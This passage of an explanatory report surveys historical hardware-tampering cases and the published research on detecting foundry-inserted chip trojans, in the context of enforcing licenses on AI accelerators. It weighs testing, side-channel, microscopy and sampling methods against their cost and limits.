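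Customers suspected the machines were rigged long before it was confirmed. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018, by which time the secret ownership had lasted almost half a century. In February 2020, The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF confirmed the operation in reports based on internal CIA and BND histories. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main findings that November.

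The NSA has also tampered with network equipment after it left the factory. An internal NSA document from 2010 describes how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. A photograph shows workers opening a Cisco carton. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. Cisco said it had not cooperated, and it later began sending some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the customer.

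In September 2024, thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously, and the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the pagers' battery packs during manufacture and sold the devices through front companies under the brand of a Taiwanese firm. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing wrong. The operation became known because Israel set the explosives off. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged responsibility that November.

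In all three cases, the state either owned the supplier or took physical possession of the goods, so it did not have to persuade an independent manufacturer to betray its customers. The Crypto AG case is closest to the problem of chip licensing, since the buyers relied on hardware whose maker answered to an adversary. However, anyone who carefully compared the machines with their design would have found no difference.

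Two of these operations became known through leaks and the third through its own effects, but none through the victims' inspections. Selection may partly explain this, because a government that finds tampering in its equipment may prefer to keep quiet and feed the spies false information. Still, these examples give little reason to expect that buyers will notice sabotage through routine checks.

### Has anyone found a foundry trojan in a commercial chip?

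No public source appears to have confirmed that a foundry added a trojan to a commercial chip. Researchers put all the fabricated trojans described earlier into their own designs as experiments.

The ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military and civilian uses, is frequently cited as a possible case of a hardware trojan. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way to get into it. An attacker with the right key could read or change the configuration that customers load into the chip. Its American manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing in a backdoor, and other experts thought the feature was probably left over from factory testing. Either way, it was part of the original design, so the foundry had made the chip correctly.

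After Syrian radar failed to stop an Israeli air raid in 2007, commentators speculated that the radar contained chips with a hidden kill switch. Nobody has publicly shown such a chip, and electronic jamming or a network attack could also explain the failure.

The documented cases of bad chips mostly involve counterfeits. In 2011, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as a fictitious company and requested military-grade parts under nonexistent part numbers. They received at least 40 offers from vendors in China and obtained fake parts from several. The exercise showed how poorly some suppliers check what they sell, but counterfeiters can make money from chips that seem to work without altering a foundry's masks.

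The lack of publicly known foundry trojans is weak evidence that none exist. Few people open chips to look for them, and Krebs on Security notes that the military tends to classify the deliberate supply-chain tampering it discovers. However, people could cite secrecy in support of almost any claim.

### China's allegations against Nvidia

Suspicion can affect the chip trade even without published proof. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator designed to comply with US rules on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips and claims that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It asked Nvidia for documents but published no technical evidence.

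Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. His argument denies China's allegation, but it is equally an objection to license enforcement, because a licensing scheme would put a documented version of the shut-off China claimed to fear into every chip.

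Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, according to press reports, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to pause work on it. It is hard to say how much the backdoor allegation contributed, because China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. A security warning gave officials a respectable reason to reject a chip that Washington had only recently agreed to let Nvidia export to China.

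The argument continued after Nvidia developed tracking software that customers can choose to install. China's regulator questioned whether such features could serve as backdoors, TRT World reported, and Nvidia again denied it. When President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. A built-in license check, unlike the tracking software, would be compulsory, so a government worried about foreign control of its data centers would have a stronger reason to refuse the chip, even without a hidden circuit in it.

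## Looking for trojans by testing and measuring chips

Inspectors who have the chips can look for hidden circuits without cutting the chips open. In functional testing, they run a chip on chosen inputs and check its outputs. In side-channel testing, they measure its power use, delays or magnetic field for signs of circuitry that should not be there. Both methods leave the chip usable, so inspectors could check far more chips this way than with methods that destroy them.

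### What functional tests can find

Suppose a trojan fires when a 64-bit register, which stores a single number, holds one particular value. The register has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and a year of random tests would have less than a 0.2 percent chance of triggering the trojan. A thousand chips tested in parallel could cover every value in about seven months. But the attacker could use a 128-bit trigger instead, which needs only about twice as many gates and makes the search about 18 billion billion times longer.

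Testers who have the chip's design can improve on random tests. Attackers often build triggers from signals that are already in the chip and rarely take a certain value. Testers can simulate the design to find such signals, then use software to search for inputs that produce the rare values more often. As an invented example, suppose a trigger needs four independent signals to take their rare values at once, and each does so in one random test out of 1,000. All four would do so together once in a trillion tests. If the chosen inputs raise each signal's chance to one in ten, that becomes once in 10,000 tests.

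*COVERT* (2026) extends this approach to off-the-shelf processors, whose design the buyer doesn't have, by using tests that make unusual events inside the processor more likely. But directed tests help little against a trigger that compares ordinary data with a secret number. Each bit of the data is 0 about half the time, so the tests have no rare signal to target.

An A2-type trigger is even harder to detect. Digital simulation cannot show its capacitor charging, and the simulated design would not include a trojan that the foundry added. Tests that produce each rare event only once or twice would not charge the capacitor enough to fire the trigger.

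Testers also have to notice when a trojan fires. Yang and colleagues point out that most software runs the same whether or not it has operating-system privileges, so a test could trigger A2 and still pass. A license bypass would show up only if the chip had no valid license at the time, so testers would have to search for the trigger on unlicensed chips, which are supposed to run slowly or not at all.

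Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) report in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that routine acceptance tests give "negligible protection" against changes that preserve a chip's normal behavior. The more reliable forensic methods take days to weeks per device, so the researchers propose measuring power use as an intermediate step to select chips for the slower examination.

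### Comparing chips by power and delay

Every transistor that switches uses a little energy, and even an idle one leaks some current. An added circuit therefore changes a chip's power use, and a wire that feeds an extra gate takes slightly longer to switch. These effects are hard to attribute to a trojan because chips without one also differ from each other.

The first method for finding fabrication trojans by measuring chips, IC fingerprinting, dates from 2007. Testers run fixed inputs on chips they trust, measure power or emissions, and calculate the average and the usual spread. They then run the same inputs on a suspect chip and flag it if its result is too far from the average. With a threshold of three standard deviations and normally distributed variation, they would wrongly flag about 27 in 10,000 trojan-free chips. A lower threshold would catch smaller trojans but cause more false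 alarms.

Delay fingerprinting works the same way, but testers time how long signals take to travel from input to output. Both methods suit simple circuits whose outputs depend only on the current inputs, because testers can try every input. A processor's outputs also depend on what it has stored, so it has far too many states to try. The developers of IC fingerprinting said a trojan had to make up at least 0.01 percent of the circuit for the method to detect it. A2's trigger covers about 0.0006 percent of the Michigan chip.

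### A2's margins

Yang and colleagues could not measure the trigger's power use directly, so they simulated it. The smaller version used 0.5 microwatts. The larger one, whose capacitor has thicker insulation, used 5.3 nanowatts. These figures assume the attack program is switching the trigger's wire as fast as it can. In ordinary use the wire hardly switches, so the trigger uses even less power.

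The whole chip used between 6 and 24 milliwatts, depending on the program, and the measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction. The table shows how small the trigger's share is, and how much smaller it would be in an AI accelerator that draws about a kilowatt. The accelerator figure assumes the trigger would use the same power, which newer transistors would change.

| Chip | Total power | Share used by the 0.5-microwatt trigger | Share used by the 5.3-nanowatt trigger |
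|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan chip at rest | 6.2 milliwatts | 1 part in 12,000 | 1 part in 1.2 million |
| Michigan chip on its most demanding program | 23.7 milliwatts | 1 part in 47,000 | 1 part in 4.5 million |
| AI accelerator at full load | about 1 kilowatt | 1 part in 2 billion | 1 part in 190 billion |

Repeating measurements helps a little, because averaging *N* of them divides random error by √*N*. If the 3-microwatt variation were random error with that standard deviation, a tester would need about 324 measurements to bring three standard deviations of the average down to 0.5 microwatts, and nearly 3 million to reach 5.3 nanowatts. But averaging does not remove real differences between chips. If two trojan-free Michigan chips differed by 1 percent in power use at rest, the gap would be 62 microwatts, more than a hundred times what the smaller trigger uses. For the accelerator, a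 1 percent difference would be 10 watts.

A digital trojan would be only slightly easier to detect. By the paper's figures, a hundred of the smallest gates switching as often as A2's wire would use about 6.5 microwatts, or about one 150-millionth of a kilowatt.

The trojan also adds very little delay. Yang and colleagues simulated the wire that feeds the trigger and found that it switched about 1.2 picoseconds later, which is 0.03 percent of the 4-nanosecond clock cycle (the paper prints 0.33 percent). The delay on one wire does not shrink as the rest of the chip grows, unlike the trojan's share of total power. On a chip with a 2-gigahertz clock, the same delay would be 0.24 percent of a cycle. But testers would have to time the right wire out of billions, and Yang and colleagues think an on-chip circuit able to measure so short a delay would be too large and use too much power to be practical.

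### When every chip comes from the suspect plant

Fingerprinting needs golden chips, which are chips known to be free of trojans, as a baseline for comparison. Under the untrusted-foundry model there are none. If the foundry altered every chip, comparing the chips with each other won't reveal the trojan either, because they all contain it.

If the foundry altered only some chips, the measurements may fall into two groups. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the golden chip by measuring many chips, letting software sort the results into clusters, and opening one chip from each cluster to compare it with the layout. If a tenth of the chips contain the trojan, there should be two clusters, and one of the two opened chips reveals it. If every chip contains the trojan, there is only one cluster, and the chip opened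 from it reveals the trojan.

The procedure fails if the measurements are too coarse to separate the altered chips from the clean ones. All the chips then fall into a single cluster, and if a tenth of them are altered, the one chip the inspectors open has a 90 percent chance of being clean.

Machine learning does not by itself remove the need for trusted reference chips. Thummala and colleagues train their software only on power measurements from untampered microcontrollers, so it needs no examples of trojans. However, a buyer whose only supplier is the suspect foundry may have no untampered chips to train it on.

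Testers can also compare a chip with itself at different times. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) record a chip's electromagnetic emissions during many separate encryptions. They convert each recording into an image of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. A neural network reduces each image to a set of numbers, and a statistical model uses these to sort the recordings into clusters. A second, clearly separate cluster suggests that something in the chip switched on.

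The researchers tried this on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. The chip ran AES encryption with four different trojans. In one test, the trojan switched on about halfway through 1,000 encryptions and stayed on. The two clusters were centered near 0.06 and 0.8 on the researchers' scale, with hardly any spread, so the trojan was easy to see.

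The method can detect a triggered trojan only if the trojan fires during the test, and the researchers knew how to trigger theirs. It also does not flag a chip if the average probability that a recording is abnormal is below 20 percent. The paper expects that a triggered trojan may appear in only 2 to 5 percent of recordings, which would normally be too few for the chip to be flagged.

Some trojans, including most dopant changes, are always active, so testers can't compare a chip's behavior before and after the trojan turns on. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) both look for signs of these trojans in a chip's electromagnetic emissions without using a golden chip. A license bypass probably needs a trigger, so these methods matter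 more for trojans that leak keys or weaken random numbers.

### Sensors inside the chip

A sensor next to a trojan picks up much less of the rest of the chip's activity than an instrument outside the package does. Hou and colleagues' monitor counts how often a guarded wire switches and does not measure power. It is meant to detect what activates A2 rather than the trojan's faint electrical effects.

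A designer has to choose which wires to guard. *Eternal-Thing 2.0* (2021) describes a solar power supply for small connected devices, in which a comparator guards one reset wire that an A2-type trojan could use to interrupt the circuit. The comparator checks whether voltage builds up on the wire when it should not. This is sensible in a small circuit with one obvious target, but in an accelerator the foundry could pick an unguarded wire. A trojan like DELTA, which *SPICED* describes, need not even use a quiet wire.

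Other sensors monitor a whole region of the chip. *LATENT* mentions thermal sensors that check for unusual temperatures and current sensors that check for sudden spikes. Yang and colleagues doubt that either would catch A2, because its payload acts too briefly to warm the chip and its trigger moves very little charge at a time. CHEST's *Analog Trojan Detection Circuits and Validation Methods* (2021), a research plan from Northeastern University, proposed looking for brief changes in the supply current during production and in use. The plan included a prototype chip to test whether this works on A2 and similar trojans.

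*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) describes sensors built into an AES chip that TSMC made in 65-nanometer technology, with trojans included for the experiment. Wires in the top two metal layers form coils that pick up magnetic fields from the circuits below. The coils divide the chip into 16 overlapping areas, so a suspicious signal also shows roughly where the trojan is. This is better evidence than an FPGA experiment because both the sensors and the trojans were in manufactured silicon. But the foundry makes the coils, as it does any monitor on the die, so a foundry that plants a trojan could also tamper with them.

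In a package with several dies, one die could check another for trojans. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses sensing circuits on one die to estimate the impedance of the shared power network, which is how strongly the network resists changes in current. Extra circuitry on a neighboring die slightly alters this impedance. The researchers used an FPGA made up of several dies and compared 500 measurements of an AES circuit containing a trojan with 500 from a clean version. A hostile foundry could not tamper with the sensing die if a trusted plant made it, but the comparison still needs measurements from a clean neighboring die.

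Hou and colleagues' monitor only interrupts the processor, so under chip licensing, an owner who wants the trojan to fire could ignore it. The monitor would need to send inspectors a report that the owner cannot block or forge.

### Magnetic images of a working chip

A quantum diamond microscope measures the magnetic fields produced by the currents in a chip. Inspectors place a thin diamond on the chip and light it with a green laser. Nitrogen atoms in the diamond sit next to gaps in its crystal structure, and these defects glow red. Microwaves of certain frequencies dim the glow, and a magnetic field shifts those frequencies. Inspectors photograph the diamond while varying the microwave frequency, and a computer can then calculate the field at every point in the picture.

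Ashok and colleagues were the first to use this microscope to look for trojans. Each image covered a square 3.7 millimeters across at 600 by 600 pixels and took one to five minutes. They put clean and altered circuits on the same FPGA, locked the original circuit in place so that only the trojan changed, and took 80 images of each version. The software then sorted the images without labels identifying the version.

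For a set of trojans in AES circuits, it classified 87 percent of images correctly. It missed the trojan in 2 percent of the altered images, raised a false alarm in 3 percent of the clean ones, and could not assign about 10 percent to any cluster. The triggered trojans in this set stayed dormant throughout, so the result is more relevant to license bypass than one that depends on activating the trojan.

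Smaller trojans were much harder to find. The team also tested simple comparators, counters and registers of different sizes. It missed about 10 percent of images containing the larger ones, but 37 percent across all sizes. The smallest trigger the team reported detecting made up 0.5 percent of the circuit's logic. That trigger was outside the field of view, but the software recognized it by changes in the wiring that supplied it. The team left this case out of the 87 percent average.

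An image of the same size taken on an H100, whose die measures 814 square millimeters, would contain about 1.3 billion transistors. Half a percent of that is nearly 7 million transistors, while a 100-gate trojan has about 400. To detect such a trojan, the microscope would have to be far more sensitive, or the software much better at using the layout to predict what each small area should look like.

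The experiment did not cover A2 or dopant changes. Ashok and colleagues give the microscope's noise floor as about 0.1 microamps. At the Michigan chip's 1-volt supply, the smaller A2 trigger draws about 0.5 microamps, but only while the attack program is running. The larger one draws about 0.005 microamps even then. So the microscope might just detect the smaller trigger during an attack, if nothing nearby changed, but would probably miss both in a routine inspection.

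The team also used one FPGA for every test, which removed the differences between chips. They left those differences for a later study, but the differences matter a great deal for a method that depends on clustering many chips. Lenz, Perryman and Martynowych (2024) think the instrument shows promise, but they base this on earlier experiments and physical limits (*Hardware Trojan Detection Potential and Limits with the Quantum Diamond Microscope*).

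Most of the recent progress has been in finding accidental faults. In February 2025, the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* described mapping currents in advanced multilayer chips as the next step. By December, *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) had applied the method to an iPhone chip in a stacked package. An October 2026 conference paper, *Breaking the Sensitivity and Speed Barriers of Quantum Diamond Magnetic Microscopy*, argues that the usual heat- and light-based tools cannot reliably show weak or buried currents in the kinds of packages AI accelerators use.

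Better fault-finding should also help people looking for trojans, but trojans are harder to find. Engineers looking for a short circuit already know that the chip is faulty, and the fault often carries a steady current. Inspectors looking for a dormant trojan have neither advantage. Fine details also blur as the diamond gets farther from the circuits, so Ashok and colleagues removed the FPGA's packaging to bring the diamond closer.

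### Reading transistors with a laser

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of a die. In laser logic state imaging, testers add a small ripple to the supply voltage and scan the laser across the chip. Only transistors that are switched on change the reflected light in time with the ripple. The image shows the state of every powered gate in the scanned area, including gates in a trojan that has never been triggered.

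*Trojan Awakener* (2021) used this technique to look for dormant trojans on FPGAs. In *Trojan-D2* (2023), Parvin, Goli and colleagues object that FPGAs are a poor substitute for chips altered at a foundry, because the software that configures an FPGA may rearrange the whole circuit when someone adds a trojan. A foundry would leave the original circuit almost untouched. *Trojan-D2* proposes comparing the laser image with one calculated from the designer's layout, so inspectors would need a trustworthy layout file but no golden chip.

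Parvin and colleagues added three trojans to the layout of a 28-nanometer processor, each taking up less than 0.1 percent of the chip's area. Comparing calculated images of the clean and altered layouts revealed the added gates. But this was a simulation that gave every transistor of the same type the same reflection, so an extra gate was almost bound to show up. In real chips, reflections vary because of small differences in manufacturing. The researchers suggest adding reference transistors around the chip to measure this variation, but the suspect foundry would make those too.

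The laser also has trouble separating the smallest transistors. The finest detail it can separate is about 0.5λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA describes how sharply the lens focuses. With the paper's values of 1,300 nanometers and 3.5, that is 186 nanometers. A standard cell in current accelerators is about 200 nanometers tall, so one spot of light would cover several transistors. Some newer processes also deliver power through the back of the die, which puts metal in the laser's path.

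Scanning is also slow. Parvin and colleagues estimate that scanning a real version of their processor core, which is about 60 micrometers on each side, would take from minutes to a few hours. An H100's die is about 226,000 times as large in area. Even at one minute per core-sized area, a full scan would take 157 days.

Inspectors could instead scan only the license circuits and their immediate surroundings. The trigger could be anywhere on the die, but a payload that forces the result of a license check has to connect to the circuit that makes or carries out the decision. Petrie's security blocks are small enough that inspectors might be able to scan a sample of a few dozen.

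## Looking for trojans by imaging chips

An electron microscope can show details a few nanometers across, so it can distinguish transistors that laser imaging blurs together. Inspectors who have the layout file can check whether each cell on the die matches the design, but the examination destroys the chip.

### How the comparison works

A chip's standard cells lie under all the metal wiring, so inspectors usually image them from the back. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues milled away most of the silicon behind the transistors and dissolved the rest with a chemical that left the circuits in place. They then imaged the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope. Each image covered only a tiny patch, so the team needed several thousand images for four small chips.

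Software joins the images into one picture and lines it up with the layout file. Puschner and colleagues had to correct the picture's perspective as well as shift and rotate it, because small errors in joining the images had distorted it into a slight trapezoid. The layout file gives the position and type of every cell, so once the picture is lined up with it, the software can cut out each cell.

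Where the file has a filler cell, the software looks for vias, the small vertical metal plugs that connect a working cell to the wiring. A via there suggests that somebody has added circuitry. Where the file has a working cell, the software compares it with another cell of the same type on the same chip, so inspectors need no golden chip. The software flags any mismatch, and a person decides whether the cause is a deliberate change, a manufacturing defect or a speck of dirt.

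This comparison shows only whether the chip matches the file, so it misses any trojan that was already in the design. A designer who wanted to hide a trojan could also give inspectors a file edited to match the chip.

Even with an honest file, inspectors need a list of the foundry's legitimate changes. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues note in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* that a foundry may reroute wires, add or remove contacts, and sometimes move or resize cells so that more dies work. They assume that the foundry will tell the designer about these changes. A hostile foundry could list part of a trojan as a legitimate change.

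Images taken from the back also miss most of the wiring. To find a change that affects only the wires, inspectors have to remove the metal layers one at a time from the front and photograph each. Vashistha and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a whole chip this way takes months and uses up 50 to 100 chips, because the process ruins many specimens before the settings are right. They estimate that their own method, which works from the back, needs one chip and can be done in hours.

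### The Bochum study

The most informative public test of this procedure is the study that Puschner and colleagues presented in May 2023. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team used chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer technology. Trojans could not be added to the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead. To the software, a cell missing from the file is the same as a cell added to the chip. His colleagues then searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what he had changed or where.

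The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, which Puschner called a very good rate.

According to slides by Puschner and colleagues, four changes on each chip imitated added cells and six imitated replaced ones. The team found all 16 added cells across the four chips, but only three of the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. The result for added cells is encouraging for anyone looking for A2, which needs an added cell. Still, with only 16 attempts, the miss rate for added cells could be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

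Moos made his changes at random positions, but a foundry would look for the change that is hardest to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to study which change a foundry might choose. They first improved the detection method by locating the vias in up to 50 examples of each cell type and working out the typical pattern, instead of comparing whole pictures of cells. Their software then found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometer chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometer chip, where the software mistook bright specks for vias.

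They then compared the cell types and found pairs with opposite functions but identical via patterns. An inverter, for example, turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the 1 on unchanged. The 28-nanometer cell library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometer library had none. If a foundry swapped the two cells in such a pair, software that relies on vias could not tell which one was there, even with perfect images.

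Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the layout of a small open-source processor. In the 28-nanometer version, replacing two cells gave every program the highest privileges and required no new wires. Nobody manufactured the altered processor. The change has no trigger, so a test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. A license bypass would need a trigger, and the researchers expect that adding one to their trojan would require replacing significantly more cells.

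A designer can prevent these swaps by leaving out the cell types that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues left the nine cell types in the five pairs out of their 28-nanometer design, its area increased by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. The foundry could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

There is little evidence on newer chip technologies. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as cells shrink and their layouts become more regular, but they had only one 28-nanometer library to study. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this kind of trojan detection below 20 nanometers, the limit that *TroLL* reported in 2023. Engineers have stripped a 10-nanometer chip layer by layer and photographed individual vias, but they did so to recover the layout, not to find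 a trojan.

### False alarms on a large chip

By the university's figures, the software wrongly flagged about one cell in 3,000. At that rate, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 33,000 false alarms, and one person spending a minute on each would need about 14 40-hour weeks to check them all. The slides count 3.4 million cells instead of 1.5 million, probably because they include filler cells. That count would lower the estimate to about 15,000 false alarms.

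A large accelerator probably has many more than 100 million cells. The 28-nanometer chip had nearly 1.5 million, including fillers, in 0.96 square millimeters. At the same density, an 800-square-millimeter die would have about 1.2 billion cells and produce about 300,000 false alarms. Current accelerators pack their cells more tightly.

Cleaner specimens would reduce false alarms. Debris or dust caused 161 of them, and Puschner says that a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip. Inspectors could also photograph two chips and examine only the cells that the software flags on both. If the software flagged one cell in 3,000 at random on each chip, it would flag only about 11 of 100 million cells on both.

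Look-alike cells and the foundry's legitimate edits would still cause false alarms in the same places on both chips. And if the foundry altered only part of the order, a real trojan could appear on one chip and not the other, and inspectors would dismiss it as dirt.

### How long the imaging takes

Puschner and colleagues spent 23 to 53 hours photographing each chip, while their software needed two to five hours to find the differences. Imaging time depends on the area, the width of each pixel and how long the beam stays on it. Halving the width of the pixels quadruples their number. Asadi's *Trojan Scanner* lists times from one second to almost 31 days for a chip 1.5 millimeters on each side. The one-second image has pixels about 3 micrometers wide, which is much too coarse to show a cell.

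Several groups have tried to speed up imaging. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes scanning the whole chip coarsely, then taking detailed pictures of the interesting places. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes photographing part of a graphics processor with 331 electron beams at once.

The table scales these groups' times to a die of 800 square millimeters, assuming one microscope, one layer, and the same pixel width and speed across the die. It leaves out preparation and failed attempts.

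| Imaging | Published time and area | Pixel width | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashistha and colleagues, a quick setting | 52 minutes for 2.25 mm² | 49 nm | 13 days |
| Vashistha and colleagues, a slow setting | 265.5 hours for 2.25 mm² | 10 nm | almost 11 years |
| Puschner and colleagues, 28-nanometer chip | about 36 hours for 0.96 mm² | not stated | 3.4 years |
| Al Hasan and colleagues, a goal for 22-nanometer chips | under a day for 16 mm² | not stated | under 50 days |
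| Nickell and Zeidler, 331 beams | 0.6 seconds for 0.04 mm² | 5 nm | about 3 hours |

The last figure is the most promising, but it comes from the microscope's manufacturer, Zeiss, and leaves out the time spent moving the chip between pictures. An 800-square-millimeter die would need about 19,000 pictures. If each move took one second, the whole scan would take a little over eight hours.

Pixels 5 nanometers wide may also be too coarse for the newest chips. Imaging the die with 1-nanometer pixels would require 25 times as many, and 331 beams would take more than three days, not counting the time for moves. A single beam that spent 2 microseconds on each pixel would take about 51 years. At one byte per pixel, the images of a single layer would fill 800 terabytes.

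Inspectors can save most of this time by photographing only the license circuits. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would cover about 4 square millimeters of an H100, and photographing them would take about six days at the speed of the 28-nanometer scan. The images would show added or replaced cells inside the blocks, but they could miss a wire that carries a signal from a trojan elsewhere on the die unless the inspectors also checked the metal layers above.

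The foundry's own quality checks are no substitute for this imaging, partly because the foundry is the party under suspicion. Time also limits what the checks can cover. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes* quotes an executive at PDF Solutions, a chip-data company, who says leading fabs can hold a wafer for a little under two hours between steps. In that time, a traditional electron-beam tool can check only a small fraction of a die or wafer.

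### How many chips to destroy

If the trojan is in the normal masks, every chip has it, so imaging one chip is enough, provided that the comparison can reveal the trojan. But Ashok and colleagues point out that a foundry could use a separate mask to alter only part of a batch, if the attack were worth the extra cost. The foundry wouldn't have to record which chips it had altered, because a cooperating owner could find them by running the trigger program.

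Suppose a share *f* of the chips has the trojan, and someone the foundry cannot influence picks *n* specimens at random. If inspectors recognize an altered chip with probability *s*, they find the trojan in any given specimen with probability *fs*, and in at least one of the *n* specimens with probability 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of chips are altered, inspectors need to check 299 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming their checks are perfect. If they catch only 92.5 percent of the altered chips they check, which matches the 37 of 40 changes found in Bochum, they need to check 323. If only 0.1 percent of chips are altered, they need to check 2,995 even with perfect checks.

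If each accelerator costs $30,000, 299 specimens would cost about $9 million and 2,995 about $90 million. Photographing 299 large dies at the speed of the 28-nanometer scan would take one microscope about a thousand years. A microscope with 331 beams and one-second moves would take about 105 days.

Vashistha and colleagues are too optimistic about sampling. They use a standard plan from industrial quality control to conclude that if 80 chips from an order of 1,000 are clean, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that the other 920 are clean. But if 35 of the 1,000 chips had a trojan, a random sample of 80 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time. If only one chip were altered, inspectors would have to destroy 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

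The figure of 323 has a different weakness, because the formula treats each check as independent. Altered chips from the same masks have the same change in the same place. If dust hid the change on one chip, inspectors will probably see it on the next altered chip. But if the foundry swapped two cells that look identical, inspectors using the same method will miss the swap every time.

In the worst case, *s* is the chance that the method can reveal this change at all, so the chance of success is *s*[1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ]. With 323 specimens, that chance is about 89 percent instead of 95, and it could not rise above 92.5 percent even if the inspectors destroyed every chip. To do better, they would have to examine some specimens by a different method, such as photographing the wiring from the front.

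Inspectors can also reduce the number of specimens they need by taking one from each wafer. A foundry normally exposes a whole wafer through the same masks, so if one chip is altered, the others on its wafer should be too. If an order of 10,000 chips came from 200 wafers, one specimen from each wafer would be certain to include any alteration, while 299 random specimens might not. Inspectors could also use dies that failed their electrical tests, since these come from the same masks and can't be sold. Both methods depend on the foundry's records of which wafer each die came from.

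### X-rays and infrared light

Inspectors would not need to rely on samples if they could see a chip's cells without destroying the chip. In X-ray tomography, a computer combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional model. Commercial laboratory machines typically show details of 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have reached 4 nanometers with a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, but few inspectors could use one routinely.

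Fonseca and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a laboratory instrument with a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers. It imaged an area of about 25 by 10 micrometers on a 130-nanometer chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the group's previous detector. The researchers think the new instrument could have produced images of similar quality in less than two hours.

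Even so, imaging a die of 800 square millimeters would take more than 3,600 years at the 10-hour speed and about 730 years at the two-hour speed. The resolution is also too coarse to show details inside a modern standard cell. The researchers destroyed the specimen by thinning it to six circuit layers and a few micrometers of silicon. They then coated its back with platinum, which gives off X-rays when an electron beam hits it.

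Ordinary X-ray inspection is more useful for checking a package, where inspectors may be looking for an extra die or a changed interposer. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026), a case study of CoWoS, reports that materials of similar density are hard to tell apart, stacked layers can hide defects, and large solder bumps distort the image around them. The fine wiring layers in an interposer are particularly hard to resolve. An inspector would therefore have a much better chance of seeing an extra die than a few changed wires.

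An infrared camera can photograph circuits through the back of a die without thinning it. This is fast and can cover the whole die, but infrared light blurs together the transistors in a modern cell, as it does with the laser. Vashistha and colleagues warn that infrared imaging would miss small trojans. The images can still show how the large blocks of memory and logic are arranged, which might be enough to catch a substituted die.

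Infrared inspection could show more if designers built tiny optical markers into standard cells, so that each type of cell looked different under near-infrared light. Dorschel and colleagues cite proposals to do this. Without such markers, inspectors could use X-rays and infrared light to check every package for wrong or extra parts, but they would have to destroy sample chips to check their cells.

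### What images show of dopant changes

Standard electron-microscope images miss most dopant changes. Vashistha and colleagues say their method detects changes in the doped regions, and it can when the outline of a region changes, as when a foundry resizes a transistor. But they tested it on edited pictures of a smart-card chip and had no specimen with the wrong dopant inside an unchanged outline.

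With special preparation and settings, an electron microscope can show differently doped regions as lighter or darker. Dorschel and colleagues expect that doing this evenly across a whole die would be extremely costly, because it probably takes more careful preparation, more microscope time and more specimens. X-ray images barely distinguish the regions, because dopants make up only a small fraction of the atoms, and infrared images are too coarse to show the dopants in a single transistor.

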